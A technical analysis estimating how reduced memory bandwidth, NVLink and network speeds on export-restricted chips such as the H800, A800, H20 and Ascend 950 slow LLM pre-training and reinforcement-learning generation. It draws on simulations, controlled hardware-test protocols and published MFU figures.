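### Intel's sixteen-fold sweep

Tithi and colleagues at Intel found a much larger effect in simulations of 8,192 GPUs. Raising memory bandwidth from 3 to 48 TB/s multiplied the throughput of the 1.8-trillion-parameter mixture-of-experts model by about 4.5 (4.2 in the paper's summary table). Throughput rose by a factor of 3.2 for a 29-trillion-parameter model and 2.63 for the dense GPT-3.

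Under the simple formula, a job that spends 15% of its time on memory-limited work could gain at most 18% from any increase in bandwidth. A 4.5-fold gain from 16 times the bandwidth requires a memory-limited share of about 83% at the start:

1 ÷ (0.17 + 0.83 ÷ 16) = 4.5

The share is so high because 3 TB/s is only a tenth of the 30 TB/s of memory bandwidth that this GPU's design calls for. With an FP8 peak of 9,200 TFLOPS, its threshold at 3 TB/s is about 3,070 operations per byte, compared with about 590 for an H100 at FP8. Many large matrix products are then memory-limited, along with the usual low-intensity operations. An H100 would have the same threshold if its memory bandwidth fell from 3.35 to about 0.65 TB/s.

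Most of the sweep is therefore of little use for estimating the effect of a moderate cap on a current chip. To match an H100's balance of FP8 arithmetic and memory bandwidth, the simulated GPU would need about 15.6 TB/s, so halving the H100's bandwidth corresponds to cutting the simulated GPU's from 15.6 to 7.8 TB/s. The gain between 3 and 48 TB/s doesn't determine the slowdown over that narrower range, because operations stop being memory-limited one by one as bandwidth rises.

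Tithi and colleagues varied memory capacity separately, on 512 GPUs. Increasing memory from 80 gigabytes per GPU to an unlimited amount raised the 1.8-trillion-parameter model's throughput up to 4.9-fold, and most of the gain came below 320 gigabytes. At 80 gigabytes, the best layout split each layer over 16 GPUs, and communication for tensor and expert parallelism took 79% of the time, compared with 1.6% at 640 gigabytes. Too little capacity slows training mainly by forcing more traffic onto the links between chips, so a chip with both little memory and slow links could lose much more performance than one would expect from estimating the two effects separately.

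### Two Ascend chips with the same compute die

Huawei's Ascend 950 series could provide a cleaner test than the H100 and H200. According to Epoch AI, the 950PR and 950DT share a compute die. The 950PR has 128 gigabytes of memory at 1.6 TB/s, and the 950DT has 144 gigabytes at 4 TB/s, so their capacities are close but the 950DT has 2.5 times the bandwidth. Epoch AI expects the 950PR to make up about half of the 1.5 million Ascend chips that Huawei produces in 2026.

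Training measurements of the 950PR and 950DT still seem to be missing, which is unsurprising since the 950DT was due only in the fourth quarter of 2026. Huawei designed the 950PR for the stage in which a deployed model reads a user's prompt. That stage processes many tokens at once, so it uses memory similarly to a forward pass in training.

At 1,000 TFLOPS in FP8, the threshold is 625 operations per byte for the 950PR and 250 for the 950DT. The 950PR's threshold is close to the H100's 590, so its memory is not unusually slow for its arithmetic. If 13% of a 950DT's training step were memory-limited, as in the Llama test on the H200, the step would take about 0.13 × 1.5 = 20% longer on the 950PR. This estimate is more likely to be too low than too high. FP8 training would probably have a larger memory-limited share, and matrix products with intensities between 250 and 625 would also slow down.

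A tester would need to check which version of the 950DT is in the server. Epoch AI's production estimate includes a version with 96 gigabytes, which would give the slower chip the larger memory.

### Generation during reinforcement learning

These estimates are all for training on existing data. In reinforcement learning, the model also generates its own training data. It writes responses to problems, a program or another model scores them, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely. Generating the responses takes most of the time, and memory bandwidth limits the speed of much of that work.

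To generate one token for each of many responses, the chip reads all the weights once and does two operations per weight for each response. At two bytes per weight, the intensity is about one operation per byte per response, so an H100 would have to work on about 295 responses at once to reach its threshold, and an H20 on 37. A larger batch raises throughput in generation because more responses share each reading of the weights. *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) contrasts this with the training phase, where increasing the batch on a chip from 1 to 32 makes the pass take 32 times as long, so throughput doesn't change.

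The key-value cache limits this gain. It stores intermediate results for every earlier token in a response, and the chip has to read it again for each new token. Patel and Singh put the cache for Llama 3 8B at 537 megabytes per response of about 4,000 tokens. The weights take up 16 gigabytes, so an 80-gigabyte chip can hold the caches for about 119 such responses. With that many, the chip performs about 27 operations per byte of weights and caches it reads, which is below even the H20's threshold.

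A chip with 141 gigabytes of memory could hold about 230 of these responses and would generate roughly 11% more tokens per second at the same bandwidth. The gain is small because the chip must read a separate cache for each added response.

Generation isn't always memory-limited. *EfficientRollout* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) finds that it often starts with enough short responses to keep the arithmetic units busy. As responses finish, the batch shrinks, and the last few long ones run with low arithmetic intensity. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports that the first GPU to finish sat idle for about 76% of the generation phase.

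The table combines published shares of step time spent on generation with two caps on memory bandwidth. The third and fourth columns assume that memory bandwidth alone limits generation and that the rest of the step doesn't slow down. *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding* (Iso, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) measured two 8-billion-parameter models on 32 Nvidia GB200 GPUs. One model had already been trained to write out its reasoning, and the other started as a base model without that training.

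| Measurement | Generation share of time | Slowdown, bandwidth cut by 30% | Slowdown, bandwidth halved | Halved, only a quarter of generation time memory-limited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iso and colleagues, base model | 66% | 28% | 66% | 17% |
| Iso and colleagues, reasoning model | 72% | 31% | 72% | 18% |
| Kim and colleagues | Nearly 70% | 30% | 70% | 18% |
| *History Rhymes*, code, responses up to 16,000 tokens | 84% | 36% | 84% | 21% |
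| *History Rhymes*, mathematics, responses up to 16,000 tokens | 91% | 39% | 91% | 23% |

*History Rhymes* puts the generation share above 95% for limits of 32,000 tokens or more, so longer reasoning makes reinforcement learning more sensitive to memory bandwidth.

The last column allows for time that generation spends on neither arithmetic nor reading memory, such as starting each small program on the GPU. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) tested models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with one response at a time. On an H100, reading the data at full bandwidth would take 19% to 31% of the actual time per token, and about 25% on average. On Nvidia's L4, which has much slower memory, the share reached 81%. If the remaining time is fixed overhead, halving an H100's bandwidth would lengthen generation by about a quarter. Better software removes overhead, so it makes generation faster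 but also more sensitive to a bandwidth cap.

Many developers run generation and training at the same time on separate chips. In one such test by Iso and colleagues, with 12 servers generating and 4 training, the training servers spent 10.4 seconds of a 75-second step waiting for generation. This wait suggests that generation determined how long the whole step took. If halving the memory bandwidth doubled generation time, the step could take nearly twice as long, which would add far more than another 10.4 seconds. Moving servers from training to generation would recover some of the loss, but the longest responses would still have to be generated one token at a time.

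The H20 has 15% of the H100's arithmetic rate but 19% more memory bandwidth. If the reasoning model's step had the same proportions on an H100, and generation were entirely memory-limited, the whole step would take about 2.4 times as long on the H20, compared with 6.7 times as long for purely arithmetic-limited training.

An estimate of the slowdown for a complete model has to weight the slowdown in each phase by that phase's share of the unrestricted training time. Suppose pre-training takes 70% of that time and reinforcement learning takes 30%. If halving memory bandwidth slows pre-training by 13% and reinforcement learning by 72%, the total slowdown is about 31%. If reinforcement learning slows by 18% instead, the total is about 15%.

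## Measuring the penalty in controlled hardware tests

Tests on real machines don't require guessing how much communication overlaps with arithmetic, because the measured step time already reflects it. No public like-for-like test of the H800 against the H100 on a large training job appears to exist. But researchers have deliberately slowed network cards and compared less closely matched servers. Their results help in judging early press estimates of how fast the H800 and A800 train.

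### Ways to restrict bandwidth

The easiest method is to lower the rate of the network cards. In *TRANSIT*, Kim, Satchanov and colleagues (2026) did this on H100 servers, using the configuration tool mlnx_qos to cap the cards at 100 gigabits per second instead of 400. A tester can then alternate between the two speeds without changing the chips, servers or software.

Capping a network card does not fully reproduce a slow network, because the switches still run at full speed and transfers are less likely to delay one another. The cap also slows any other traffic on the card. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024) describes DeepSeek's older Fire-Flyer cluster, which uses one network for both training traffic and file storage. On such a cluster, slower loading of training data could look like a communication penalty.

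Every server in a test needs the same bandwidth cap. Kim and Satchanov's team trained the model Llama 4 Scout on 64 H100s in 16 servers and limited one server's network to 100 gigabits per second. Throughput of the whole job fell by half, because the chips exchange data in groups and each group waits for its slowest member. One misconfigured server could therefore slow the baseline run enough to hide the penalty completely.

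Restricting the scale-up link is harder. Nvidia's NCCL library has a setting that turns off direct transfers between GPUs, but the data then travels through the server's main memory over PCIe. On an H100, PCIe carries at most 64 GB/s each way, less than a third of the H800's NVLink rate, so this test restricts bandwidth more than the H800 does, and it also adds latency. If the driver supports running NVLink at half speed, the test is much closer, because half of the H100's 450 GB/s is 225 GB/s and the H800 has 200 GB/s.

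Slowing the scale-up link can also slow traffic between servers. DeepSeek saw the reverse effect when it added NVLink bridges between pairs of GPUs in the Fire-Flyer servers. Each pair could then add up its gradients before passing them on, and the speed of an all-reduce between servers rose from 6.3–8.1 GB/s to more than 10. (DeepSeek rewrote the all-reduce program to use the bridges, so not all of the gain came from hardware.)

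The third method is to run the same job on two products, such as the A100 and A800. According to Lenovo Press' *ThinkSystem NVIDIA A800 PCIe 4.0 GPUs*, NVLink speed is the only difference between these two chips. But a tester compares whole servers, which may also differ in processors, network cards, cooling and power limits. For example, Lenovo offered the A800 both as a 300-watt card and as a 500-watt water-cooled module.

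Even clusters with the same chip can differ a lot in MFU. Patel and Nishball report that one of Google's H100 cloud services reached about 10% lower MFU than average on models the size of Llama 70B, and 15–20% lower on mixture-of-experts models. A gap that large between an H100 cluster and an H800 cluster could easily be mistaken for the effect of the H800's slower NVLink.

The type of network may matter less. In a test on 64 H20s in Tolly's *Reports & Publications*, all-reduces reached 231.2 GB/s over Ethernet and 230.7 GB/s over InfiniBand, using network cards of the same speed. Testers comparing an Ethernet cluster with an InfiniBand one should still run an all-reduce test like this first, since a badly configured network of either type can be much slower.

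### A test protocol

1. Fix the model, text length, batch size, number format, software versions and power limit.
2. Measure the bandwidth that the chips reach at each setting, using messages as large as those in the training job.
3. Let the job warm up before timing it. A few dozen steps are usually enough for a dense model, but a mixture-of-experts model may need several hundred.
4. Record the time per step, and record exposed communication and idle pipeline time separately.
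5. At each lower bandwidth, time both the layout that was fastest at full bandwidth and the best layout for the new bandwidth, as in a simulation.
6. Test at least three bandwidths and several cluster sizes.
7. Run each setting several times, alternating between settings, and report the spread as well as the average.

Step 2 matters because the cap may not be the bottleneck. Each Fire-Flyer server has a network card rated at 25 GB/s, but An and colleagues measured only 1.6–4.8 GB/s for NCCL's all-reduce. The servers' main processors limited transfers between a GPU and the card to about 9 GB/s. Halving the card's rate would probably have changed little, so a tester might have concluded that training doesn't need much bandwidth.

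Tests that use small messages can also miss a bandwidth restriction. *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested Hopper GPUs, the generation of the H100 and H800, with NVLink at 400 GB/s. Transfers between two GPUs didn't fully use the link until messages reached about 128 megabytes, and the highest one-way rate was 174 GB/s.

Mixture-of-experts models need the long warm-up because their traffic changes as they learn which experts to use. Li and colleagues followed a model with 1.3 billion parameters for its first 500 steps. Average traffic between GPUs rose before leveling off, and it became more evenly spread. Testers can avoid the warm-up by starting from a partly trained model.

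For step 4, there is an easier method than using a profiler. Li's team found that a GPU's arithmetic speed stayed about the same whether the GPU worked alone or in a group of up to 64, provided that its share of the model and the microbatch size didn't change. A tester can therefore time the arithmetic on one GPU, then subtract that time and the idle pipeline time from the full step time. Most of the remainder is exposed communication.

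The baseline needs as much tuning as the restricted setup. In Patel and Nishball's benchmark of GPT-3 on 128 H100s, splitting each layer over four GPUs was faster than splitting it over all eight in a server, even with full-speed NVLink. An eight-way split cuts the matrices into pieces too narrow for the chip to multiply efficiently. A tester who assumed an eight-way split would start from a slow baseline and overestimate the effect of cutting NVLink.

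For step 6, the tester must decide whether the total batch grows with the cluster. Patel and Nishball kept the batch per replica constant as they went from 64 to 2,048 H100s. The MFU of Llama 70B fell slightly in BF16, from 54.5% to 53.7%. In FP8 it fell more, from 38.1% to 35.5%, probably because faster arithmetic leaves less computation time in which to overlap the same transfers.

Losses are larger when the total batch size is fixed. In one such test, DeepSeek trained its 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on 40 to 640 of Fire-Flyer's GPUs. Compared with perfect scaling from 40 GPUs, efficiency was 93% at 320 GPUs and 76% at 640, so a test that stopped at 320 would have missed most of the loss.

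Some of that loss comes from idle time in the pipeline rather than from the network. The model ran in ten pipeline stages, and at 640 GPUs each replica had only 72 texts per step to keep them busy. If each microbatch was one text and DeepSeek used a standard schedule, idle pipeline time alone would lower efficiency to about 90%. The protocol therefore records idle pipeline time separately.

Suppose that step times vary by 3% from run to run at each bandwidth setting, and the average slowdown is 10%. The slowdown measured from a single pair of runs is then uncertain by about 5 percentage points either way. That is precise enough to distinguish a 10% slowdown from a 30% one, but not reliably from a 5% one.

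### Llama 70B with network cards at 400 and 100 gigabits per second

Kim and Satchanov's team, from the University of Illinois and IBM, focused mainly on jobs that need many GPUs only for their memory. Their system, TRANSIT, moves whatever doesn't fit in GPU memory to the server's main memory, and the GPU reads the less frequently used parts directly from there. The same job can run on fewer GPUs, which also reduces the traffic between servers.

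The team measured this effect by training Llama 3 70B first with the network cards at full speed and then with their speed capped. Some runs used only fully sharded data parallelism (FSDP), and others used tensor parallelism inside each server and FSDP between servers. The last column of the table is a range calculated from the measured ratio.

| Layout | GPUs | Throughput at 400 ÷ throughput at 100 | Slowdown at 100 | Possible slowdown at 200 |
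|---|---|---|---|---|
| FSDP | 24 | 1.5 | 50% | 0–17% |
| FSDP, with TRANSIT | 8 | 1.3 | 30% | 0–10% |
| FSDP and tensor parallelism | 16 | 2.4 | 140% | 20–47% |
| FSDP and tensor parallelism, with TRANSIT | 8 | 1.5 | 50% | 0–17% |

The range comes from how transfer time grows as bandwidth falls. A transfer that takes one second at 400 gigabits per second takes two at 200 and four at 100, so the first halving adds one second and the second adds two. With a fixed schedule, arithmetic can overlap with no more of each later second than of the first added second, so the first halving causes at most a third of the total slowdown. The second halving can at most double the step time, so the step time after the first halving must be at least half the final one. For the job with a ratio of 2.4, halving the network speed would therefore lengthen each step by 20–47%.

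The same model on the same type of chip slowed by 50% in one layout and 140% in another. Batch size probably explains much of the difference. Each of the four GPUs in a server processed its own text with FSDP alone, but the four appear to have shared one text with tensor parallelism. The server still had to collect most of the weights from other servers, so it did only about a quarter as much arithmetic for each byte it received.

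Running the job on fewer servers reduces the share of the weights each one has to receive. With four servers, each holds a quarter of the weights and has to receive the other three quarters. With two, each has to receive only half. That is a third less, and the team measured exactly that reduction in traffic per server.

At 100 gigabits per second, throughput per GPU rose 44%, from 112 TFLOPS on 16 GPUs to 161 on 8. At 400 gigabits per second, the published ratios imply about 270 TFLOPS on 16 GPUs and 240 on 8, so the same move would have lowered throughput by roughly 10%. Reading from main memory takes extra time, so it helps only when the network is slow enough.

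The 8-GPU job still finishes later. Its total throughput at the lower speed is 8 × 161 = 1,288 TFLOPS, compared with 16 × 112 = 1,792 TFLOPS for the 16-GPU job, so training takes 39% longer but uses 30% fewer GPU-hours. A company would benefit from using the smaller group if it had other work for the other eight GPUs and didn't need a single model as soon as possible.

These results don't transfer directly to the H800. The team cut the scale-out network to a quarter of its speed, but the H800 has a slower scale-up link and normal network cards. The jobs were also tiny compared with a frontier training run. The results are most useful as a check on calculations and simulations, because an analyst can try to reproduce all four ratios with one model.

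### Fire-Flyer and the DGX A100

DeepSeek's comparison of its own servers with Nvidia's superficially resembles a test of slow interconnects. Its Fire-Flyer cluster has about 10,000 PCIe A100s, which plug into standard slots. According to An and colleagues, the cluster generally achieved 80% of the performance of Nvidia's DGX A100, which uses the faster SXM version of the chip, at 60% of the cost. They estimate that the whole cluster, including its network, cost about half as much.

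| | Fire-Flyer server | Nvidia DGX A100 |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 8 A100s, PCIe version, 40 GB | 8 A100s, SXM version, 40 GB |
| NVLink, both directions added | 600 GB/s, within pairs only | 600 GB/s, among all eight |
| Network cards, 200 gigabits per second each | 1 | 9 |
| Main memory | 512 GB | 2,048 GB |
| Power | 2,500 watts | 4,200 watts |
| Matrix multiplication, 16-bit | 220 TFLOPS per GPU | 263 TFLOPS per GPU |
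| Matrix multiplication, TF32 format | 107 TFLOPS per GPU | 131 TFLOPS per GPU |

The comparison measured only matrix multiplication, where the Fire-Flyer GPUs reached about 83% of the speed of the DGX's. A GPU multiplies matrices without exchanging data with other GPUs, so the links between chips didn't cause this 17% loss. The paper attributes the gap to differences in specifications between the two versions of the card. It doesn't describe a training job that ran on both systems, so the 80% figure can't be used to estimate the interconnect penalty either.

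Fire-Flyer's own training results are more informative. Every eight GPUs share one network card, which gives each GPU about 3 GB/s of network bandwidth. A training step of the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model took 64.1 seconds on 64 GPUs and 9.7 seconds on 512. Assuming six operations per parameter per token, and that the stated batch of 4,096 counts texts, MFU was about 51% on 64 GPUs and 42% on 512. A fairly small dense model can evidently train well on a very slow network.

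The same step times imply a scaling efficiency of 82%, but the paper gives 91%. The paper's figures for the mixture-of-experts model do agree with the published step times. Scaling efficiency compares a cluster with a smaller part of itself, so it doesn't measure how much faster the larger group would have been with a DGX's nine network cards.

Fire-Flyer's speed could depend more on its software than on which of the two versions of the A100 it used. DeepSeek wrote its own all-reduce program, which adds gradients on the CPU while the GPUs continue computing. Training the image model VGG16 with it took half as long as with PyTorch's standard NCCL-based method. A tester who used only the standard method would have blamed the hardware for much of the extra time.

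### MLPerf

MLCommons' *MLPerf Training* benchmark doesn't appear to include any A800 or H800 training results to compare with those for the A100 or H100. Participants train a model to a fixed quality and tune their software for their own hardware, so entries for a restricted chip and its unrestricted counterpart would come close to measuring the residual penalty if they came from the same company, in the same round and with the same number of chips. Comparing H100 and H200 entries wouldn't measure it, because both chips have the same NVLink speed.

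### The early press estimates

Around the same time in 2023, two figures for the restricted chips spread through the press. One was that the A800 runs at 70% of the A100's speed. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Chinese A800 GPU's Performance Revealed* credits this figure to a short story about demand for Nvidia's chips on the Chinese site MyDrivers, and describes no test. Tom's Hardware then reduced the A100's arithmetic specifications by 30% to estimate those of the A800.

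AleksandarK's TechPowerUp article, *NVIDIA A800 China-Tailored GPU Performance within 70% of A100*, gave the same reduced specifications and called them "rough napkin math". TweakTown's *Performance for NVIDIA's cutdown A800 GPU for the Chinese market revealed* repeated the claim from Tom's Hardware and described the chip as an A100 running at 70% capacity.

This reading is wrong because the A800 has the A100's full arithmetic speed, as Lenovo Press confirms. The 70% may be the ratio of the two chips' NVLink speeds (400 ÷ 600 = 67%), rounded up, but that is a guess.

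The 70% figure is also hard to believe as an estimate of training speed, because it would mean that each training step takes 43% longer. NVLink transfers take 1.5 times as long on the A800 as on the A100, so they would have to fill at least 86% of the A100's step time to cause that delay. In the example of a dense model split eight ways, the calculated slowdown was only 8%, even with no overlap.

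The H800's figure is better sourced. Reuters reported in May 2023 that the chip would probably take 10% to 30% longer on some AI tasks and could double some costs. LBCI's *China's AI industry barely slowed by US chip export rules* (2023) and Taipei Times (2023) carry the story. The story attributes the estimate to "industry experts", but the only expert it names as giving that range is Naveen Rao, then chief executive of MosaicML, a company that helped customers train models efficiently.

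Rao estimated a "10-30 percent system slowdown" but did not cite a test, and Nvidia had not yet started shipping the H800 in large numbers at the time. Rao also expected engineers to get around the limit with better algorithms, so the range is probably an estimate of the slowdown without those improvements. It is unclear whether the range refers to training time or throughput. If throughput fell by 10–30%, training would take 11–43% longer.

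The doubled cost comes from an anonymous industry source, who described a hypothetical chip that takes twice as long as a US one to train a model, raising the cost from $10 million to $20 million. The H800's lower NVLink bandwidth could double training time only if NVLink transfers took up at least 80% of each training step on the H100. The story also includes Tencent's estimate that the H800 would cut its largest training job from 11 days to 4, but Tencent was comparing the H800 with its existing systems, not with the H100.

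Later evidence makes Rao's range look reasonable for the large dense models of the time. GPT-3 has a hidden width of 12,288. At that width, the formula for tensor parallelism gives an H800 slowdown of 13% if engineers split each layer over four GPUs and 27% if they split it over eight, assuming no overlap and peak arithmetic speed.

Measurements by Li and colleagues suggest a similar range. Their Hopper GPUs have the H800's arithmetic and NVLink speeds, although the paper doesn't name the chip. Across eight dense models on three generations of GPU, tensor-parallel communication took 10–45% of each step. If an H800 spent that share of its time on NVLink transfers, which an H100 would finish in 44% as much time, each step would take 6–33% longer on the H800 than on the H100.

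The upper end may be too high for the H800, because the 10–45% range includes older GPUs with slower connections and because the software recomputed activations, which adds two all-reduces per layer. But FP8 arithmetic would make communication a larger share of the step, and the slowdown could exceed 30%. Rao's range does not apply to a model like DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek trained without tensor parallelism.

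## Inferring the penalty from published training reports

Several developers have published training speeds for runs on restricted chips, and others have for runs on full-bandwidth A100s and H100s. These reports do not show that restricted chips reach lower MFU. The A800 runs compare well with A100 runs, and DeepSeek's H800 run is only slightly below Meta's on H100s. But MFU varies among full-bandwidth runs by more than the bandwidth restriction is likely to lower it, so a small or moderate penalty could easily go undetected.

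### One rule for all reports

Developers count operations in different ways, so the first step is to recompute MFU wherever a report allows it, using the BF16 peak and the common rule of six operations per active parameter. Reflection AI uses this rule for its Beam model. The rule leaves out attention, which made up only about 2% of Beam's operations. It misses a larger share in small models. In *ForgeTrain*, attention accounts for 15% to 27% of the operations in models with 130 million to 1 billion parameters.

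Wei, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Skywork*, give enough detail to work through an example. Their company, Kunlun, trained a 13-billion-parameter model on 512 A800s at 1,873 tokens per second per chip. The published dimensions give 13.55 billion parameters, excluding the input embedding:

6 × 13.55 billion × 1,873 ÷ 312 trillion = 48.8%

Kunlun reports 56.5%, which implies about 94 billion operations per token. The model needs that many if the count includes the whole attention matrix.

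The length of the run provides a second check. At the reported speed, 512 chips would process 3.23 trillion tokens in 39 days, and Kunlun says it trained on 3.2 trillion in that time. Either the run had almost no stoppages or the company calculated the duration from the speed.

The other older reports need more guesswork:

- **LLaMA 65B.** Meta's model processed 380 tokens per second per chip on 2,048 A100s. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* converts this to an MFU of 49.5%, and the common rule gives 47.5%.
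- **Amber.** *LLM360* (2023) reports 582,400 tokens per second on 224 A100s for this model of 6.7 billion parameters, or 2,600 per chip. The common rule gives 33.5%.
- **GLM-130B.** *GLM-130B* (2022) reports an MFU of 32.5% and a hardware utilization of 43.3%, which includes recomputation. The team trained on 400 billion tokens during 60 days of access to 768 A100s, so the common rule gives at least 25%, even if stoppages took none of that time.
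- **Baichuan 2.** Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2023), in *Baichuan 2*, report more than 180 TFLOPS on 1,024 A800s but do not explain the count. This is 58% of the chip's peak if it includes only the model's own operations, and an MFU of 43% if it includes full recomputation.
- **Llama 3 405B.** Patel and Nishball quote an MFU of 41% from Meta's paper. Attention could account for up to 8% of the operations in a model of this shape, so the common rule gives 38% to 41%.

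The table shows these runs and DeepSeek-V3, whose reported MFU depends on how much of the attention matrix the FLOP count includes. All of them predate 2025 and are now outdated, because chips and software have changed a lot.

| Run | Date | Chips | Model | Text length (tokens) | Format | Reported MFU | MFU by the common rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan 2 | 2023 | 1,024 A800 | Dense, 7 and 13 billion | 4,096 | BF16 | 43% or 58%, from TFLOPS | – |
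| Skywork-13B | 2023 | 512 A800 | Dense, 13 billion | 4,096 | BF16 | 56.5% | 48.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 2,048 H800 | Mixture of experts, 37 billion active | 4,096 | FP8 | 38.9% or 43.7% | 34.6% |
| GLM-130B | 2022 | 768 A100 | Dense, 130 billion | 2,048 | 16-bit | 32.5% | At least 25% |
| LLaMA 65B | 2023 | 2,048 A100 | Dense, 65 billion | 2,048 | 16-bit | 49.5%, from tokens per second | 47.5% |
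| Amber | 2023 | 224 A100 | Dense, 6.7 billion | 2,048 | BF16 | – | 33.5% |
| Llama 3 405B | 2024 | About 16,000 H100 | Dense, 405 billion | 8,192 | BF16 | 41% | 38–41% |

Comparing the most similar runs is better than averaging the restricted and unrestricted rows, because averaging would mix dense models with mixture-of-experts models and clusters of 224 chips with clusters of 16,000.

### A800 runs against A100 runs

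Skywork-13B and Amber are a fairly close match, since both are small dense models from 2023 trained on a few hundred chips. By the common rule, Skywork-13B reached 48.8% utilization on A800s and Amber reached 33.5% on A100s, so each restricted chip did 46% more useful arithmetic per second. The A800 cannot be faster than the A100, so the gap must come from something else, such as the software, the layout or the batch size.

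A newer A100 test gives a smaller gap. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) reports 774,000 tokens per second for a 7-billion-parameter model on 256 A100s at the University of Bonn, which is 41% utilization by the common rule. (The paper lists only 128 A100s in the cluster, but its figure of 144 TFLOPS per chip is consistent only with 256.) The restricted run is still ahead, even though the A100 team had more than two extra years of software development to draw on.

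Baichuan 2 and LLaMA 65B are the closest pair above 1,000 chips, though LLaMA is at least five times as large. LLaMA's 49.5% utilization is equivalent to 154 TFLOPS. If Baichuan's 180 TFLOPS excludes recomputation, the A800s were 17% faster. If it includes full recomputation, only 135 TFLOPS went into the model, and the A800 run has a 14% slowdown. Yang and colleagues do not state whether their figure includes recomputation, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the A800s were faster or slower.

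Skywork's training run should show a penalty close to zero. Its engineers used data and pipeline parallelism, with no tensor parallelism. Each server had 800 gigabits per second of network bandwidth, or 100 GB/s for all eight chips, and even the A800's slower NVLink can easily carry that much traffic. The same job would probably have run at about the same speed on A100s. Skywork's high MFU is consistent with this calculation, but it is not evidence about jobs that rely on NVLink.

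Baichuan 2 is more informative in principle because its engineers used tensor parallelism inside each server. If the model is split across eight GPUs and communication doesn't overlap with computation, the tensor-parallel formula gives an A800 slowdown of 12% for the 13-billion-parameter model and 14% for the smaller one. Good overlap would reduce the slowdown.

A 12% slowdown is too small to find in a handful of reports. The four dense A100 runs above have MFUs of 32.5%, 33.5%, 41% and 47.5%. If this spread is typical, the MFUs of two teams with identical chips will often differ by a factor of about 1.3. An analyst would then need about 20 comparable reports for each chip to detect a slowdown of that size at two standard errors. This is a rough estimate from only four runs, and more reports would not remove any bias in who publishes.

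Measurements within a single cluster are much more precise. When Zhao and colleagues trained DeepSeek-V3 on the same 2,048 H800s with two network layouts, they measured 272.80 and 272.52 billion tokens a day, a difference of 0.1%.

### The H800 against the H100

None of the older H100 reports is a good match for DeepSeek-V3. The best documented large H100 run is Llama 3 405B, which is dense, while DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. The apparent penalty also depends heavily on which Llama result is the baseline. Patel and Nishball list Meta's own run and later benchmarks of the same model on 576 to 2,304 H100s. The table compares these results with DeepSeek-V3's 385 TFLOPS.

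| H100 baseline, Llama 3 405B | Reported MFU | TFLOPS per chip | Apparent H800 slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's run, about 16,000 chips, BF16 | 41% | 405 | 5% |
| Benchmark, up to 2,304 chips, BF16 | 54% | 534 | 39% |
| Benchmark, up to 2,304 chips, FP8 | 43% of the FP8 peak | 851 | 121% |

The first two rows have the same model, chip and number format, and Patel and Nishball describe the parallelism as similar. Meta's run still has a 32% slowdown relative to the benchmark. Cluster size and software age, which are unrelated to restricted links, may explain much of this slowdown.

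Most of the 121% in the last row probably comes from the difference in model type, even though that row matches DeepSeek-V3 in number format and nearly in chip count. DeepSeek-V3 requires much less arithmetic per token than Llama, and the speed of its expert traffic depends on network cards that are the same on the H100 and the H800. An H100 cluster training DeepSeek-V3 would therefore also fall well short of the Llama benchmark.

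DeepSeek's published timings don't show how much of the loss comes from communication. Zhao and colleagues divide the 19.9-second step into pipeline phases, including 2.1 seconds of idle pipeline time, and 0.3 seconds for the optimizer. The useful arithmetic would take only 4.3 seconds at 1,770 TFLOPS, the effective peak for DeepSeek-V3's mix of number formats. The rest must include matrix products running below peak, memory-limited operations, conversions between formats, and any exposed communication, but the timings don't separate these. DeepSeek says computation and communication overlap almost completely, which suggests that exposed communication is a small part, but this is the developer's own description.

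### Reports from 2025 and 2026

Newer reports widen the spread. In mid-2025 Baidu reported an MFU of up to 47% for its ERNIE 4.5 models, according to TechNode's *Baidu open sources ERNIE 4.5 series models including multimodal MoE architecture* (2025). The largest language model in the series has 300 billion parameters, 47 billion of them active. *ERNIE-4.5-300B-A47B Pre-Training*, a page from Baidu's code repository, lists a minimum of 96 H800s and includes a launch script for 2,016 GPUs. Baidu therefore probably reached the 47% on H800s, but this is an inference.

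Baidu's figure is higher than both of DeepSeek's published values, although both companies trained mixture-of-experts models with FP8, probably on the same chip. The words "up to" suggest that Baidu's figure is a maximum, which could explain the difference, as could the way Baidu counts attention.

Most of the unrestricted runs in this period report much lower MFU. *Mecellem Models* (2026) reports a median of 20% to 21% for a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on up to 400 H100s. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports an average of 21% on A100s. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports a range of 20% to 33% for its 70-billion-parameter model, which was trained on the Swiss supercomputer Alps.

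H100 runs can also reach a high MFU. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports 558 TFLOPS per chip on 128 H100s, an MFU of 56%. The paper also divides this throughput by 794.5 TFLOPS, an estimate of the fastest matrix multiplication an H100 can reach in practice, and gets 70%. Putting the 70% figure in a table of ordinary MFUs would overstate the run's MFU, and so the H100's advantage, by a quarter.

| Run | Date | Chips | Model | Reported MFU | MFU by the common rule |
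|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE 4.5 | 2025 | Probably H800 | Mixture of experts, 47 billion active | Up to 47% | – |
| *Deep Ignorance* | 2025 | 128 H100 | Dense | 56% | – |
| *Mecellem Models* | 2026 | 400 H100 | Dense, 1.7 billion | 20–21% | 19% |
| *EngGPT2* | 2026 | Up to 512 A100 | – | 21% | – |
| *Tucano 2 Cool* | 2026 | 256 A100 | Dense, 7 billion | 46%, from TFLOPS | 41% |
| *Apertus 1.5* | 2026 | 2,048 GH200 | Dense, 70 billion | 20–33% | – |
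| Beam | 2026 | 6,144 GB300 | Mixture of experts | 21% | 21% |

Beam is the most striking evidence that fast links don't guarantee high MFU. Its GB300 chips have more than four times the H800's NVLink bandwidth, and fast links join the chips across a whole rack. Yet its MFU by the common rule was 21%, compared with 34.6% for DeepSeek-V3 on H800s. Each GB300 still did 38% more useful arithmetic per second than an H800, because its peak arithmetic rate is more than twice as high.

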